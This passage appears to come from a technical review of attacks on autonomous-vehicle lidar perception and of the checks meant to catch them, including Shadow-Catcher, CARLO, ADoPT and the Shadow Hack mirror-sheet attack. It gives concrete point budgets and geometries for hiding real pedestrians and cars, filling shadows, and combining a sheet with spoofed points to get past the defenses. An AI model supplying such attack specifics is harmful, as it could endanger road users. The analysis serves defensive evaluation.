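The researchers plotted every combination that an attacker could reach with 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 points. They concluded that an attacker needs 200 points or more, because none of the combinations crossed the boundary. The calculation favors the attacker by assuming that they know the boundary and can place every point perfectly, but it also assumes that the shadow starts without clusters. In fact, 13.8% of genuine shadows already contain clusters, which may put them closer to the boundary. Many of these shadows probably belong to objects with something larger behind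 them, such as a child in front of a van.

Newer lasers have added around 1,000 false points to the data from a moving car's lidar and several thousand to the data from a stationary one. A thousand points could form 50 clusters of 20, which would probably look like ordinary road to the classifier. Hau and colleagues don't say how far above 200 the limit is.

With a large budget, invalidation is most useful against large objects nearby, because each false point replaces one of the object's own. An attacker who can move nearly all of a nearby pedestrian's 455 or so points has already removed the pedestrian from the scan and doesn't need the check to reject it. A car at the same distance has about 2,040 points and keeps 85% of them after the attacker moves 300. The detector would still report the car, and Shadow-Catcher might then delete it.

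The second classifier can also let ghosts pass in a new way. On open road 5 to 10 m from the sensor, a circle with a radius of 20 cm contains about 27 ground points. If a ghost covers 90% of the rays, about three ground points remain, too few for a typical cluster. The classifier could then mistake the ghost for a real object under attack and keep it. Moving the classifier's boundary to catch such ghosts would make real objects easier to invalidate.

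### Turning CARLO against a real car

Nobody seems to have published a direct invalidation attack on CARLO, so its likely behavior has to come from its rules. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 rays aimed at a real car's box return a point, and 150 of those points lie behind the box. If the attacker moves k of the car's points behind it, the penetration ratio becomes

g = (150 + k) / 2,000

CARLO's slow test is more exposed, because a single false point behind the car makes a row of cubes inside it look free. The near face of the box has about 43 cubes. If an attacker aims one false point through each, the rays spread apart with distance and cross about (6/r)² of the cubes in the layer r metres from the lidar. Averaged over the depth of the box, from 6 m to 10 m, that is 60% of the cubes.

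| Points moved behind the car | Penetration ratio | Share of the box freed by false points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 43 | 0.10 | about 60% |
| 100 | 0.13 | over 90% |
| 450 | 0.30 | nearly all |

A hundred well-spread points at any distance behind the box could thus make a real car fail the slow test. CARLO would probably still accept the car, because a ratio of 0.13 is low enough to pass the fast test. Running the slow test on every object directly ahead would remove this protection.

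Pedestrians don't have the same protection, because CARLO's fast test is often inconclusive for them. A pedestrian's box has only about 14 cubes on its near face, and as few as 14 false points could make most of the box count as free space. This assumes the program follows CARLO's published definition, but the version Hau and colleagues rebuilt may not have.

CARLO rejected parts of real objects in an experiment designed for another purpose. *You Can't See Me*, the 2023 conference paper on using a laser to hide real obstacles from lidar, reported success against both CARLO's ray-tracing test and a method that finds hidden objects by their shadows. To hide a pedestrian from PointPillars alone, the attacker had to erase a strip 3.34° wide on average, but only 2.7° with CARLO running. For vehicles, the width fell from 8.77° to 7.98°. A narrower strip was enough because PointPillars sometimes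 recognized the remaining fragment, which CARLO then deleted as a ghost. The researchers set CARLO's threshold to zero, so the effect may be different at the normal setting.

An attacker can also undermine a density check by moving points. Losing 200 points reduces a nearby car's density by 10% and a pedestrian's by 44%, so the pedestrian is again the easier target. The evaluation of the local objectness predictor did not include this attack.

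An attacker could also defeat the search for hidden objects by filling their shadows with points. The search divides the ground into cells 0.3 m wide and looks for empty ones. The shadow of the 1 m tall child in the earlier example covers about 7.5 square meters, so one point in each of roughly 85 cells would fill it. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide an object and disturb its shadow at the same time, but leave that case to future work.

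MirrorGuard is the only other program here with a direct test of this kind. Bouferroum and colleagues report that objects beside a phantom had small losses, but that a car darkened to the phantom's brightness kept all its points once it was 3 m away.

### Erasing an object's past

ADoPT flags an object if none of the last ten sweeps contains points where it should have been. An attacker could use a laser to delete a real pedestrian's points for ten sweeps, or one second, and then switch it off. ADoPT would flag the pedestrian in the next sweep because they would appear to be new. One sweep later, it would find their points in the previous sweep and stop flagging them, so the check would extend the pedestrian's disappearance by only a tenth of a second.

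The result would be much worse if the program also deleted flagged points from its history, as Cho and colleagues propose, because the vehicle could then keep deleting the pedestrian long after the attack ended. Jamming would probably work less well than clean removal. It produces false returns on nearly every pulse, as Yoshida and colleagues describe, and some of these would land near the pedestrian, where the program would mistake them for the pedestrian's history.

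Accepting new objects that appear near hidden space would help if the laser had left a gap in the scan, since the program would treat the gap as unknown space, but not if the attacker had moved the points to positions behind the pedestrian. The rays would then seem to have crossed free space.

An attacker might also corrupt the history by disturbing the vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* notes that CARLO, ADoPT and 3D-TC2 do not protect this estimate. If a check uses it to line up earlier sweeps, a one-meter error shifts every past object by a meter. Parked cars, walls and pedestrians could then all look new at once. The software could detect this pattern and stop deleting objects until the history is reliable again. ADoPT should be less exposed because it estimates motion from the points themselves. No published study has tested any of these attacks on temporal checks.

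### Shadow Hack

An attacker can also create a shadow with no object in front of it. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in their Shadow Hack attack with the mirror sheet described earlier, which leaves a patch of road without lidar points that some detectors classify as a car. The attacker can leave before the target vehicle arrives, and other cars can drive over the sheet.

The researchers modeled the patch as a trapezoid 5 m long and varied the widths of its two ends from 1 m to 4 m. For each shape, they counted how often PointPillars reported a car at distances from 7 to 17 m. Two shapes tied for the best result, and they chose the smaller, 1.4 m wide at one end and 1.6 m at the other.

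In a comparison of three materials on five lidars, the mirror sheet removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the road points on average, depending on the lidar. Infrared-blocking window film was less consistent, and infrared-absorbing cloth worked well only on the VLP-16.

In simulation, the attack succeeded almost every time on PointPillars from 11 to 21 m and on SECOND-IoU, a detector that divides space into small cubes, from 8 to 23 m. It never succeeded on PointRCNN, which draws boxes around points it has classified as belonging to objects. For the physical test, the researchers used a 64-beam lidar to record 50 scans of a real sheet from each of five distances.

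| Distance to the sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The lidar was stationary in this test, and the detectors accepted any box with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold. The attack's success also varies with the surroundings. In *WIP*, a 2024 paper on an earlier version of the attack, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues reported success rates on PointPillars from 4% to 100% across ten simulated city scenes, with an average of 58%. The attack also depends on KITTI's labels, as described earlier.

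Adding a camera didn't help when the software accepted an object that either sensor reported. In a simulated approach of 80 frames, the camera never detected a car, but the combined system reported a car in 33 of them because the lidar detected one.

The researchers' defense, BBValidator, raises the floor of each reported box slightly to leave out road points, then counts the points inside and deletes the box if there are too few. With the floor raised by 5 cm and a minimum of eight points, it removed the false car from all 111 attacked scans. PointPillars' average precision on KITTI changed by less than 0.02 percentage points at every setting. In another test, a high minimum occasionally made the lidar detector miss a real car, though the camera still found it.

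BBValidator stops an attack that uses only a sheet, but an attacker who also fires about 20 false points into the box could get past it. Autoware's point-count program would have the same weakness.

### What false shadows mean for the checks

The 2024 paper states that Shadow-Catcher cannot detect Shadow Hack because the attack creates its own shadow. It reports no test of this claim, and the geometry suggests that Shadow-Catcher could detect the attack. The object detector places the false car on top of the sheet, but Shadow-Catcher examines the ground behind the car, where most of the road points remain. CARLO should also reject the car, since rays pass through the upper part of its box and reach the road beyond the sheet.

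A sheet placed behind a laser ghost is a more serious problem. The optimized sheet has an area of 7.5 square meters, about the same as the shadow of the example child 6 meters away. An attacker could cut a longer, narrower sheet to fit that shadow and spoof a few dozen points in front of it. Every ray that passed through the ghost would hit the sheet and return nothing. Shadow-Catcher would find an empty region, CARLO's fast test would find no points behind the box, and its slow test would have no rays to trace through it. A density check could still detect the ghost, which would have far too few points for its distance.

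The vehicle's movement could also reveal the sheet. As the sensor's distance from the far side of a real child falls from 10 m to 6 m, the shadow shrinks from 13.7 m to 8.2 m, exposing 5.5 m of road at its far end. The far edge of a sheet doesn't move, and a program could check for this difference by comparing successive sweeps, although nobody appears to have tested the idea.
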